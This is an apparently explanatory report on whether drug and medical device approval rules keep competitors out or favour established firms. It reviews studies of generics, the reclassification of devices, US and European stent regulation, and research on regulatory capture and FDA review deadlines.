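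### Two changes in the rules for old drugs

It is hard to isolate the effect of approval for new drugs, because patents, luck and scientific progress also influence who succeeds. Old drugs make this easier because their patents have expired or never existed, doctors already know them, and the main question is what a company must show before it can sell a copy.

Until 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug first approved after 1962 generally had to provide its own evidence that the drug was safe and effective, even though the original's maker had already done so. Few companies thought this was worth the money. The Congressional Budget Office found that in 1983 only about 35% of the top-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic competitor. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created the shorter approval route for generics, which does not require companies to repeat the original trials.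 By the late 1990s, nearly all top-selling drugs with expired patents had generic competition. Danzon and Keuffel report that generics rose from 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 to 80% in 2011, when they accounted for only 27% of spending.

The Act was not the only reason, since state laws also let pharmacists substitute a generic for the brand, and insurers rewarded them for doing so. But most states had passed these laws before 1984, and pharmacists could not substitute a generic until a company made one. The Act also benefited the original manufacturers, including by giving them up to five extra years of patent protection to replace time lost in trials and review. Generic entry came later for some drugs but was much easier once it was allowed.

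Even this lighter route can keep competitors out. According to figures in Mulligan's paper, the median generic application took 42 months to approve in 2015. Of the 1,447 markets with at least one approved generic that year, 323 had only one manufacturer. The FDA found that generics sold for 6% less than the brand when there was one generic, 48% less when there were two, and 56% less when there were three.

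Fees added to the problem. In 2012 Congress began charging generic makers to pay for faster reviews, including an annual fee for each facility. Berndt, Conti and Murphy, in *The Generic Drug User Fee Amendments*, argue that this structure raises barriers to entry and favours established manufacturers, which can spread the fees over many drugs. In 2017 the FDA began prioritising generics with few competitors. It approved 1,754 generic applications in the next two years, up from 1,286 in the previous two. Retail drug prices, adjusted for inflation, went from rising 3.7% to falling 1.5%. Teva, the largest generic company, blamed the new approvals for its lower profits. Changes in enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, may explain some of the change in prices, since its payments are tied to what other buyers pay.

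In 2006, the FDA moved in the opposite direction. Some medicines were so old that companies still sold them without ever having obtained approval under the modern law. The agency announced that it would remove these drugs from the market unless their makers applied for approval. As an incentive, once one company won approval for a drug, the FDA would tell the others to stop selling theirs, which left the first company with the market to itself for a time.

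The best-known case is colchicine, a gout treatment that doctors had used for centuries. One company, URL Pharma, ran a trial and won approval in 2009. After the FDA ordered the unapproved versions off the market, the price rose from about 9 cents a pill to nearly $5. The trial did benefit patients by showing that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high dose, with fewer side effects.

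That was not typical. Ravi Gupta and colleagues' *The FDA Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2017) examined 34 drugs that the programme affected between 2006 and 2015. Nearly 90% of those approved relied on published literature or tests of equivalence, without new clinical trials. Among the 26 drugs with price data, the median price rose by 37% from the two years before the FDA's action or the approval to the two years after. The number of drugs in shortage rose from 17 to 25. The study has no comparison group, and shortages of many other drugs grew during the same period, often because factories failed, so the programme may not have caused the whole rise in shortages. The price increases are easier to explain because the programme deliberately removed competitors. The US health department ended it in November 2020, citing prices and shortages, and a new administration restored it in May 2021.

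### Where approval narrowed the field

The strongest case against approval rules concerns these old drugs. More competitors entered when Congress reduced the evidence it required from generic manufacturers, and prices rose when the FDA removed unapproved competitors from the market. Neither patents nor a shortage of scientific ideas easily explains both changes. The harm came mainly from requiring companies to prove again what others had already established, or from giving one company exclusive sales for doing so.

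Approval rules most likely concentrated the work of bringing new drugs to market in the 1960s, when the small companies Thomas studied lost much of their productivity. The rules did not confine invention to large firms. Large companies still have an advantage in the last and most expensive stage, where they buy or license what smaller ones have discovered. Approval contributes to that advantage, as do marketing and insurance, but nobody has measured how much.

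## What happened when medical device rules changed?

The 1962 drug law applied to every new drug at once, so economists who wanted a comparison had to look to Britain. Device rules change one type of device at a time. In 1994, for example, the FDA announced that it would move daily-wear soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II but left extended-wear lenses in Class III. A new daily-wear lens would need only a 510(k), while a new extended-wear lens would still need a PMA, so the extended-wear lenses can serve as a comparison.

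Rogers compiled the cases from 1980 to 2015 in which the FDA moved a type of device into a less strictly regulated class, and measured how inventions, new firms, prices and injuries changed afterwards. This study is probably the most direct test of whether premarket approval keeps device makers out of a market.

### How the comparison works

Rogers analyses moves from Class III to II, which replace the PMA with a 510(k), separately from moves from Class II to I, which usually end premarket review. The main analysis of moves from Class III to II covers only 12 device types, including contact lenses, digital mammography machines, spinal fusion implants and shock-wave machines for breaking up kidney stones. Rogers left out 17 others because companies had petitioned for the change, and a company is most likely to petition when it has a product nearly ready. Patents for those 17 types jumped in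 the year of the announcement, and their long-run rise was more than twice that of the 12 types. Most moves from Class II to I came in two batches, in 1996 and 1998. The FDA wanted to free its reviewers for riskier products, and it chose the types largely by their record of reported injuries.

Rogers uses difference-in-differences. Suppose inventors file 8 patents a year for a type of device before the FDA moves it and 30 a year afterwards, while patents for similar types that don't move go from 8 to 18. The estimated effect is 22 − 10 = 12 extra patents a year. The FDA moved types at different times, so a careless version of this method would sometimes compare a type that moved later with one that had already moved. Rogers avoids this by building a separate comparison for each event and then pooling them, which economists call a "stacked" design.

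The answer depends on which devices serve as the comparison, so Rogers tries three groups. The first contains device types that had similar numbers of patents and firms in the five years before the change. The second contains types that treat the same ailment, such as the extended-wear lenses. The third contains types that the FDA moved only later, which it evidently came to see as suitable for lighter rules too. Over the decade before the change, the first group and the types that moved followed similar trends.

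Twelve events are still very few, so ordinary statistical methods would make the results look more certain than they are. Rogers instead estimates the size of chance variation from how much the comparison types fluctuated.

### More firms, and who they were

| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and new devices | up 140% to 337% | patents up 62%, not statistically significant |
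| First-time firms | up 600% (FDA submissions) | up 72% (patents) |
| Price of related procedures | no clear change | down 32% |
| Reported hospitalisations | possibly up | down 61% to 71% |

The 600% rise starts from a very low base. Before the change, a typical Class III device type attracted a firm that had never submitted a device to the FDA about once every fourteen years, compared with about once every two years afterwards. The patents were also better on average, as measured by citations from later patents, which were two to three times as frequent.

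The increase in these first-time applicants suggests that the PMA requirement had been keeping outsiders out. But entry by established firms from other types of device also rose, from 0.28 firms a year to about 1.7, and accounts for most of the increase in entrants. Newcomers made up roughly a fifth of entrants before the change and only slightly more after it. Among the additional firms that filed patents, however, nearly all were new to the field. The PMA requirement seems to have kept out both outsiders and established firms, which does not quite fit the critics' account of entrenchment.

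The evidence on firms' experience fits that account better. Submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among those with the most. The first figure is inflated because the least experienced firms had submitted few devices to begin with, but the gap is wide. Rogers also checked whether large companies had set up the newcomers as subsidiaries to protect their own assets from lawsuits. Only one of 20 new makers of spinal implants was a subsidiary, and larger firms bought only two in the following 13 years.

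Some of the early surge came from a backlog of devices that companies already had but had not thought worth taking through premarket approval. Submissions to the FDA jumped immediately, while patents rose over several years. Some of the backlogged devices were probably on sale in Europe already.

The evidence on entry is weaker for moves from Class II to Class I. Makers of most Class I devices don't file a 510(k), so Rogers has to count firms by their patents, which misses a firm that makes a cheaper hospital bed without patenting anything. The 72% rise also depends on the statistical model, and it is no longer statistically significant when Rogers estimates proportional changes directly.

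The price result needs even more caution. Rogers measures what insurers paid for procedures that use a device, not what hospitals paid for the device itself. The reported 32% fall is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 27%. It comes from 15 device types, many of them used in routine blood tests, with only two years of prices from before the change. A language model matched devices to procedures, and when Rogers instead used matches made by professional medical coders, which covered 48 types, the fall was about 13%. Prices probably fell, as they did when more generic drugs entered the market, but the size of the fall is uncertain. For moves from Class III to II, only three types have any price data, so the finding of "no clear change" is weak evidence that prices stayed the same.

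Rogers has also revised the figures considerably. The November 2023 version reported a tenfold rise in new firms after moves from Class III to II, and a 200% rise after moves from Class II to I. It estimated that moving every Class II device to Class I could be worth up to $132 billion a year, or 77% of American spending on devices. Rogers's brief on the February 2023 version had estimated $55 billion. The 2025 version drops this extrapolation.

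### Were the devices less safe?

Rogers counts serious injuries using MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports. In the tables, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per type of device after moves from Class III to II, from a base of 0.25. The rise is statistically significant against only one of the three comparison groups in the main analysis, but against all three under an alternative method of estimation. Deaths rose by nearly one a year in the preferred comparison, though the evidence for that is weaker. According to the abstract of the 2025 version, however, severe events did not increase after these moves.

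A rise in hospitalisations could mean that each device became more dangerous or that more patients had one. If surgeons fit many more spinal implants, for example, more will fail even if each implant is as safe as before. Rogers could adjust for use only when insurance claims identified the procedure, and too few Class III types qualified to separate the two explanations.

In estimating costs and benefits, Rogers assumes about one extra death a year for each device type that moved from Class III to II, values it at $10.8 million, and compares this with $32 million a year in new inventions. The inventions figure counts 20% of the stock-market value of new patents as a gain to society and treats the rest as business taken from competitors. If the right share were below about 7%, the costs would exceed the benefits.

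Rogers finds that devices moved from Class II to Class I became safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them. Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, questioned this result in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, his discussion of an earlier version at a Federal Trade Commission conference. He first pointed out that reported hospitalisations could not have fallen by the estimated 1.77 a year, because the device types that moved had averaged only 0.14 a year. The 2025 version still contains this discrepancy.

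The fall is relative to the comparison types, whose reported hospitalisations had risen. For example, if reports went from 0.14 to 2.9 a year for the comparison types and from 0.14 to 1.1 for the types that moved, the difference would be about 1.8, or some 61% of the 2.9 expected without the change. The calculation is legitimate, but it depends on the assumption that reports for both groups would otherwise have risen by the same amount.

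Fiedler doubts that assumption because MAUDE was changing at the same time. The database added reports from hospitals and other health providers in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, the year the first large batch of devices left Class II. Before then, it recorded so few serious injuries that two types of device could look equally safe only because their failures went unreported. Once manufacturers' reports arrived, the more dangerous type would show more injuries. The FDA had chosen the types that moved for their low risk, so we might expect reported injuries to rise more among the comparison types for that reason alone. Fiedler also asks why the FDA left the matched types in different classes if they were so similar.

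The 2025 version partly answers him. Rogers analyses manufacturers' reports separately from everyone else's, and serious events decline in both. This is the most useful of the new checks because the other reports did not have the 1996 jump in coverage. The decline also persists, and is somewhat clearer, when Rogers divides injuries by the number of procedures for the 15 device types with suitable claims data. Product recalls eventually fell by about half relative to the comparison types, but the recall data begin only in 2000, so they cannot show whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the change.

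None of these checks shows that the matched device types were equally risky to begin with. The safest conclusion is that removing premarket review from these low-risk devices did not cause a detectable rise in injuries. The claim that it cut hospitalisations by more than half needs better evidence from before 1996.

Fiedler's other main criticism is that the results may not apply to other devices. The FDA moves a device type from Class III to Class II when it has become confident that lighter controls are enough, and none of the 12 types was life-sustaining, so they are unlikely to resemble the average Class III device. Rogers accepts that the estimates apply only to devices at the safer end of their class.

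### Why might less review make a device safer?

One of Rogers's two explanations is liability. In the early 1990s, FDA clearance still protected makers of Class II devices from many lawsuits, so they had little legal incentive to exceed the agency's standard. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost this defence and had to weigh the cost of injuries against the cost of preventing them.

That incentive is weaker for a judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a device has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm, and a $500,000 redesign would halve that chance. A large firm without legal protection would save 0.5% of $200 million, or $1 million a year, in expected damages, so it pays for the redesign. A firm with $20 million of assets can lose no more than that, so it would save only $100,000 and doesn't redesign the device.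 A firm of any size with full legal protection would save nothing.

Rogers finds this pattern. After the move to Class I, large firms became much more likely to file patents that mention safety, and serious injuries from their devices fell more than those from smaller firms' devices. But the "small" firms in this comparison are the smallest third of publicly listed companies, because Rogers lacks data on private firms' assets. This leaves out most start-ups, for which liability should work worst. The omission matters because the lighter rules attract small, inexperienced firms. Rogers suggests requiring these firms to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to check their safety.

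In a later deregulation, in 2015, the FDA dropped the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 types of Class II devices. Most of their makers were already open to lawsuits, because the Supreme Court had weakened the legal protection for Class II devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996. Rogers finds no significant change in injuries or recalls after 2015, while the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. Rogers concludes that liability, not competition, had made devices safer in the 1990s.

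Fiedler's criticism suggests that changes in reporting could also explain the 2015 result. MAUDE's coverage was expanding in 1996 but no longer in 2015, so an improvement caused by reporting changes should also have disappeared in 2015. The timing of *Lohr* further complicates the liability explanation, because the second batch of devices left Class II in 1998, two years after the decision, when much of their legal protection had already gone. Liability may still explain part of the earlier improvement, but the 2015 result is consistent with both explanations.

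The other explanation is the age of the device type. When a type is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and premarket tests are a good way to find out. After decades of use, engineers know the common failures and have written standards to prevent them. Rogers therefore estimates the effect of reclassification on safety for each type, and finds that it was better for older types. The fitted effect turns from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves from Class III to II, and at about 63 years for moves from Class II to I. By this measure, more than 80% of today's Class III types and a quarter of Class II types are old enough to move.

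These thresholds are imprecise. The 30-year figure comes from only 25 types of device. The 63-year figure comes from 293, but the relationship with age is weak. Each extra year of age lowers the share of reports that involve a serious injury by about 0.03 percentage points, so an error of 0.3 points in the height of the line would move the threshold by ten years. Age is also hard to define. Rogers dates a type from its first patent, clinical study or FDA submission, and for one spinal fusion implant the starting date is 1953, the year of a paper about the surgical technique. Surgeons' experience with that technique is different from experience with the implants that companies now sell.

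The benefits also shrink with age, at least for moves from Class III to II. Each additional year of age reduced the gain by about 1.5 patents a year. A regulator that waits until lighter rules are clearly safe will give up many of the inventions those rules would have encouraged.

### What do the extra trials buy?

Rogers's evidence comes from devices that the FDA already thought fairly safe. The case for premarket approval is strongest for new, high-risk devices, for which the best comparison is between the United States and Europe. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open, between 2004 and 2013. Both places required evidence of safety, but the FDA also required evidence that the stent worked well, usually from a large randomised trial. In Europe, private organisations called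 notified bodies certified devices and usually accepted smaller, cheaper trials.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Stents with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Median patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Average number of manufacturers | 4 | 21 |
| Average number of stents on sale | 11 | 39 |

European doctors could use a new stent an average of 10 months earlier than American doctors, and 17 months earlier if it was a more advanced, drug-releasing stent. In a typical month, about half of the stents that European hospitals used were not available in the United States. If firms had equal shares, the HHI would be 2,500 with four firms and 476 with 21. The gap was smaller within a single hospital, where doctors typically used stents from three manufacturers in the United States and five in Europe. Patents and prices also differ between the two regions, so the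 FDA's rules may not explain all of these differences.

To find out whether the extra trials were worth this loss of choice, Grennan and Town compared European doctors' use of stents that were going through American trials with their use of stents that were not. Use of the stents undergoing trials became steadier and rose over time, while use of the others did neither. Doctors had started out equally uncertain about both groups, although the stents undergoing trials looked better on average, so the researchers conclude that doctors were learning from the trials. They found almost no sign that doctors learned from ordinary use, perhaps because nobody was systematically linking stents to patient outcomes.

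They then used a model of the market to estimate how long trials should be. Patients and hospitals would gain most if Europe required 16 or 17 more months of testing, close to what the FDA already required. The gain would be worth 7% of the total benefit they got from stents, or 5% after accounting for companies that would give up because they could not expect to recover the cost of the trials. With 12 extra months of testing, 32 new stents would enter over ten years, compared with 76 if the trials cost nothing and only caused delay. Patients would still benefit overall because the first stents to be lost would mostly be those with the poorest early results.

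In this market, then, approval reduced the number of competitors and probably left patients better off. It also helped incumbents, since part of the rise in manufacturers' profits in the model comes from companies that were already selling stents in 2004 and faced new competitors later.

The result depends on the cost of trials. Grennan and Town assume $1.6 million a month, a figure from the survey by Makower and colleagues, whose respondents were mostly small firms with a stake in the debate. If the true cost were double that, the best extra testing period would fall from 16 months to 9 in the version where companies can give up. At five times the cost, the benefit of extra testing would no longer be clearly above zero. Lower costs would strengthen the case for long trials.

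Light rules do less harm in one country when another has strict ones, because doctors can learn from the trials done there. When Grennan and Town account for what European doctors learned from American trials, the estimated gain from stricter European rules falls by more than half. If the United States had instead relaxed its requirements to Europe's level, Europeans would have lost 6.4% of the value they got from stents.

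The study cannot show what would happen without any safety checks, since both regions had them. It also treats the set of existing stents as fixed, so it misses any device that companies never developed because the trials would have cost too much. Rogers's results suggest this omission could be large.

### Devices that reached Europe first

The stent study provides little evidence about injuries, which matter most to the argument that approval screens out dangerous products, and the evidence on them is cruder. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe had approved between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27% of the devices approved first in Europe, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for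 differences between the devices, they estimated that the rate was nearly three times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2 times.

Companies chose where to launch first, and those with weak evidence had good reason to choose Europe, where the rules were easier. The gap therefore reflects both more thorough testing and weaker devices going to Europe. Both count in favour of FDA review as protection for Americans, but only more thorough testing would make a given device safer. Alerts can also follow minor faults, so the number of alerts doesn't measure how many patients were harmed.

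One of the researchers told TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that the lighter European approach might not be good for business. The researcher said European clinicians were "understandably and justifiably waiting for the clinical results from the US". That fits the pattern in stents and gives some support to the argument that approval builds demand for a new product.

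The device industry has cited studies that point the other way. Grennan and Town describe reports by the Boston Consulting Group, which found no difference in recalls between the two regions for devices sold in both. But that comparison leaves out devices that the FDA rejected or whose makers never applied, which are the ones that would show whether the screening works. The FDA responded by citing 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not. Four had caused significant harm to patients, and the agency judged that the other eight would not have met its standard of effectiveness. These cases show that some European approvals were mistakes, but not how common such mistakes were, because the FDA picked the cases to defend itself.

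Better data were scarce. A 2012 systematic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, found only two studies of European recalls, one of them funded by a device industry association. In the other, researchers asked the makers of 192 devices in British safety alerts about the evidence behind the devices' approval, and four supplied it.

### Europe tightens its rules

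Europe has since tightened its device rules, roughly the reverse of the change Rogers studied. Several implants had failed badly, including a metal hip replacement and the breast implants of the French company PIP. Sorenson (2014) notes that the FDA had refused to approve many of the recalled products. In 2017 the European Union replaced its device directives with the Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021 after a year's delay because of the pandemic. The regulation requires more clinical evidence, makes it harder to rely on data from a similar device, and puts notified bodies under stricter supervision.

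Unlike the American law of 1976, the regulation has no permanent exemption for devices already on sale. Companies needed new certificates for products they had sold for years, and notified bodies could not keep up. By October 2022 these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, while about 23,000 certificates issued under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024. Faced with possible shortages, the EU extended the deadlines in 2023, to the end of 2027 for many of the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

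The extension covers an old device only if the manufacturer does not significantly change its design. A new or substantially improved device has to meet the new standard immediately. For several years, a regulation meant to make devices safer has therefore given manufacturers a reason to leave old ones as they are. The extension also favors incumbents, since a newcomer has no old certificate to extend.

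The new rules may also affect incumbents. A company with many products has to pay for each certificate, so it may drop those that sell in small numbers even if nobody doubts their safety. Trade associations have reported that many of their members planned withdrawals, but the associations were also campaigning for lighter rules, and the planned withdrawals may not all happen. For small firms, the certificates add to fixed costs that are already a heavier burden than they are for larger firms.

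Europe's change is harder to learn from than the FDA's. The regulation covered nearly all devices at once, so Europe has no unaffected group for comparison, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and supply chains in the same years. A fall in new devices might reflect the regulation or the pandemic. A fall in injuries would be just as hard to interpret, because the regulation also changed how companies must report them.

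In December 2025, less than five years after the regulation took full effect, the European Commission proposed to relax it. Certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years, and the smallest companies would pay lower fees. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the proposal before it can become law.

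## Does the regulator favour established firms?

A regulator could favour some firms by deciding on their products sooner, even if every firm paid the same for its trials. The FDA has decided sooner on drugs from large companies. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved over 40% of the drugs from the companies with the highest sales, but only 15% of those from small companies. About a quarter of the small companies' drugs were never approved. In the paper's statistical model, a company with annual sales of $5.8 billion waited about two months less than one with $2.1 billion, and the gap between the largest company and one with no sales was about two years.

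Earlier academic studies counted only the drugs that the FDA eventually approved. Leaving out the applications that stalled or failed more than halves the estimated effect of firm size.

The traditional explanation for such a gap is regulatory capture, meaning the regulator serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler advised analysts to infer a regulation's real purpose from who benefits. By that reasoning, the large companies' faster approvals would be evidence that those companies control the FDA.

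Carpenter, Feinstein and their co-authors tested two other explanations for the advantage of size: familiarity and pressure from patients. A company with about six more earlier applications than another got approval three months sooner, and accounting for earlier applications and mergers removed 30% to 55% of the advantage. Patient pressure, which favours the first drugs for a disease, accounted for another 15% to 20%. Together the two explain as much as 70%. The estimate for patient pressure is weaker because the researchers lacked figures on many diseases and had to drop about a third of the drugs.

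A count of earlier applications could also measure a company's experience with the FDA, rather than the FDA's familiarity with the company. The researchers favour the familiarity explanation because the count mattered more for newly merged companies. A merger leaves the company's regulatory staff as experienced as before, but the FDA has to get to know the new company. They grant that this is not conclusive. The breakthrough programme helped inexperienced companies most, which suggests that a company's own knowledge matters too.

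Studies disagree about whether the advantage lasted. Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, found that between 1990 and 1992 the FDA approved drugs faster for companies that were less diversified and spent more of their resources on research. She interpreted these traits as signals that helped reviewers judge applications. In *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms* (2000), she found that differences between companies mattered less after 1992, when companies began paying fees for review. Carpenter, Feinstein and their co-authors found that the effect of a company's earlier applications halved after 1992, while the effect of its size hardly changed. Olson's later study covers only drugs approved by 1995, so it could have missed part of the size effect. *Arbiter of science* (2012), a study of 839 applications approved between 1990 and 2004,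 found that companies with higher scientific standing still got faster approval, especially after another company had withdrawn a major drug. Some advantage probably survived the reform, at least until 2004.

### A regulator that learns

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, uses a mathematical model to show how a regulator with no ties to industry could still favour established firms. The regulator in the model cares about its reputation for protecting the public, and it learns how dangerous a product is as trial results come in. A recall can't repair the damage a bad approval does to that reputation, because it only confirms the mistake. The regulator therefore has a reason to wait for results that might reveal a danger, but patients who want the product press it to approve sooner. It approves once the benefit exceeds the estimated danger by enough to outweigh the value of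 what it could still learn by waiting. The less uncertain it is about the danger, the smaller that gap needs to be.

Carpenter then splits a product's danger into a part specific to the product and a part that reflects how carefully the company works. The regulator learns something about the company from each application, so it begins the next review with less uncertainty.

Suppose the regulator will accept 10 serious injuries per 10,000 patients, and adds a margin to its estimates for uncertainty. For an unknown company's drug, it estimates 6 injuries and adds a margin of 5, for a total of 11, so it waits. For a frequent applicant's drug, it estimates 8 injuries and adds a margin of only 1, for a total of 9, so it approves. The frequent applicant gets approval first even though its drug looks more dangerous on the evidence so far. This is a simplified version of Carpenter's result that a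 familiar company can get faster approvals than an unknown one even if its safety record is below average. A bad enough record still outweighs familiarity, and in a long review the trial results come to matter more than anything the regulator knew at the start.

In Carpenter's model, the regulator applies the same rule to all companies and isn't averse to risk. The margin exists only because the regulator can learn more by waiting. Large companies do better because they apply more often.

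### The first drug for a disease

Patients are the model's other source of advantage. Carpenter assumes that people with no treatment press the regulator to approve one, and mostly stop once they have it. Pressure for AIDS drugs, for example, eased after the FDA approved AZT in 1987.

Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and every drug for it helps 60% of those who take it. The first drug helps 60,000 people. Only 40,000 people still need help when the second arrives, so it adds 24,000, and the third adds 9,600. The regulator is in the greatest hurry to approve the first drug, and its urgency falls most between the first and the second. Even if the second drug helped 80% of patients, it would add only 32,000. The second drug is more urgent than the first only if the improvement is large enough. For example, if the first drug helps 10% and the second 90%, the first adds 10,000 people and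 the second 81,000.

This protects whichever company is already selling a drug for the disease. It protects large companies in particular only if they tend to enter the market first, and Carpenter cites evidence consistent with that.

Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested the idea on 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. Later drugs for a disease took longer to approve, by 3.6 months for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of entry order. The delay depended on characteristics of the disease and hardly at all on those of the company, which fits pressure from patients better than capture. It grew after the 1962 law and did not change after 1992. The earlier study of 766 drugs found a smaller effect, with the tenth drug taking about two months longer than the first,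 and the effect disappeared when the researchers compared drugs only within the same broad category of disease.

High-risk devices showed the opposite pattern. Stern found that the first device of its kind took longest to approve, probably because the FDA had not yet settled how to test it.

Later drugs may wait longer because they must meet standards set by older drugs, as well as because patients lose interest. The University of Texas at Austin's *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (2020) describes a study by Francisco Polidoro of 291 drugs approved over 35 years. More than half of new drugs took over 20 months to be approved when the FDA had more information about existing drugs for the condition, compared with only 20% when it had less. The incumbent gains under either explanation, but only a delay from closer comparison might catch a dangerous drug.

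### Whose bad drugs get through?

Fast approvals are not necessarily mistaken. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models when a regulator's errors can be expected to favour large firms. In the model, a company knows more about its drug than the regulator does. Trial results are public, and after each trial the company can apply for approval, run another trial or give up. Some drugs are good and others mediocre. After one successful trial, the regulator would like to approve only the good drugs but cannot tell which they are, so it rejects some applications to discourage companies from submitting mediocre drugs early.

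Large companies can run another trial relatively cheaply, so they have less reason to gamble on an early application for a mediocre drug. The regulator can discourage such gambles with fewer rejections, so it approves more of large companies' early applications, including those for mediocre drugs.

After long testing, the regulator instead favours small companies. If a small company pays for another trial after its first one fails, it is making a big sacrifice, which suggests that it is confident in the drug. The regulator is therefore more willing to approve it. A large company can easily afford another trial, so the regulator learns little from its decision to continue.

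| | After short testing | After long testing |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals are commoner for | larger firms | smaller firms |
| False rejections are commoner for | smaller firms | larger firms |

Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about false approvals on two sets of American drug approvals. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they measured error by the length of the serious warnings the FDA later added to the label. For 1,071 more recent drugs, their main measure was whether at least one other highly developed country had withdrawn the drug. They measured a company's size and experience by how many drugs it had previously taken into human trials.

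The reversal after long testing has better support. Among drugs that spent a long time in development and came from more experienced companies, greater experience was associated with fewer false approvals in both sets of data. The prediction that large companies would have more false approvals after short testing has much weaker support. It held clearly only in a group of 18 drugs, and the effect was not statistically significant in the international data. Both measures are also rough, since a new warning can reflect a danger that nobody could have found in trials.

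The predictions about false rejections remain untested, because most drugs approved abroad are eventually approved in the United States too, and there is no record of the good that drugs rejected by every regulator might have done.

### The case for capture

User fees are the most obvious reason to suspect capture. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications. According to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, the law required the agency to spend the money on faster and more efficient review, and most of it went to hiring staff. In return for the fees, the FDA accepted review deadlines. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) explains that the programme lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and that the FDA risked losing it by missing its targets. The agency's budget therefore came to depend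 on meeting the deadlines it had promised the industry.

Drug companies paid the FDA user fees in return for faster review, and approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and Philipson attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws. But patient groups had wanted faster review too, and it doesn't obviously favour large companies, since each month of delay costs a small company more per sale. If Olson is right, the fees made the FDA treat companies more equally. User fees are therefore better evidence that the FDA serves the industry too eagerly than that it protects the largest companies from competition.

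Carpenter, Feinstein and their co-authors found that lobbying, a more direct route to favouritism, made no detectable difference once they accounted for earlier applications. In fuller models, only one of several estimates linked lobbying to faster approval. Foreign companies, which American law bars from contributing directly to election campaigns, got approval about two months sooner than domestic ones. Older companies waited longer than younger ones with similar sales. These results are not what we would expect if political connections sped up approval, though foreign companies may get faster approval because they bring their better drugs to the United States.

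These tests have some weaknesses. The researchers had to use lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 for the whole period. They also studied only drugs that companies had submitted, so they would miss any influence over the rules for trials, which determine who gets as far as applying. The researchers suggest that large companies may be better at working with patient groups, or may even set up their own. If so, some of the regulator's apparent responses to patients would be responses to companies.

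This evidence does not cover the effect of staff moving between the FDA and the industry. A reviewer who hopes for a job at a drug company has a reason to please likely employers, and the largest companies hire the most people. But a former reviewer can also help a company by telling it what the FDA wants to see, which would speed up its approvals without any favour from the agency. A useful test would compare reviewers' decisions on their future employers' drugs with their colleagues' decisions on similar drugs.

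### Decisions just before the deadline

The user-fee law gave the FDA a target of reviewing 90% of standard drugs within 12 months and priority drugs within six, and Congress later cut the standard target to 10 months. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before these deadlines. For priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth month and 12 times the rate in the eighth. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the target changed, so the deadline almost certainly caused the peak.

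They then compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, using 337 approvals from 1993 to 2007. The odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 3.3 times as high for the pre-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and the data are consistent with anything from about 1.5 to about 32 times.

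Haste may explain the difference. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish drug labels at the end of a review, and the researchers found that consultations with outside advisers became less common after the deadlines began. But reviewers might need the full time for drugs that raise more doubts, and those drugs would cause more trouble no matter when the FDA approved them. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching drugs on their known characteristics, and the link remained, but matching cannot account for doubts that only the reviewers knew about.

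An earlier version of this work, published in 2008, set off a debate with FDA officials. Carpenter himself, in work with Ting, found that years with faster approvals had fewer errors by one of two measures and no clear difference by the other. Both findings can be true, because the fees paid for more reviewers, who could do the same work in less time, while the deadlines may have rushed the last steps of particular reviews. The 2012 paper acknowledges that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

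The deadlines applied to companies of every size, so the extra safety problems are not evidence that the FDA favoured large ones. In the same data, though, each earlier approval a company had was associated with about 3% higher odds of a black-box warning on its new drug. A company with ten more approvals than another would therefore have odds about a third higher, but the result is only borderline significant, and withdrawals show no clear pattern.

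### What would tell capture from familiarity?

Carpenter proposes several tests, and two of them have been at least partly run:

| Question | If large firms have captured the regulator | If the regulator is learning |
|---|---|---|
| Does size still matter after accounting for earlier applications? | Yes, as much as before | Much less, or not at all |
| What determines the advantage of early drugs? | The companies' political strength | How well patients are organised |

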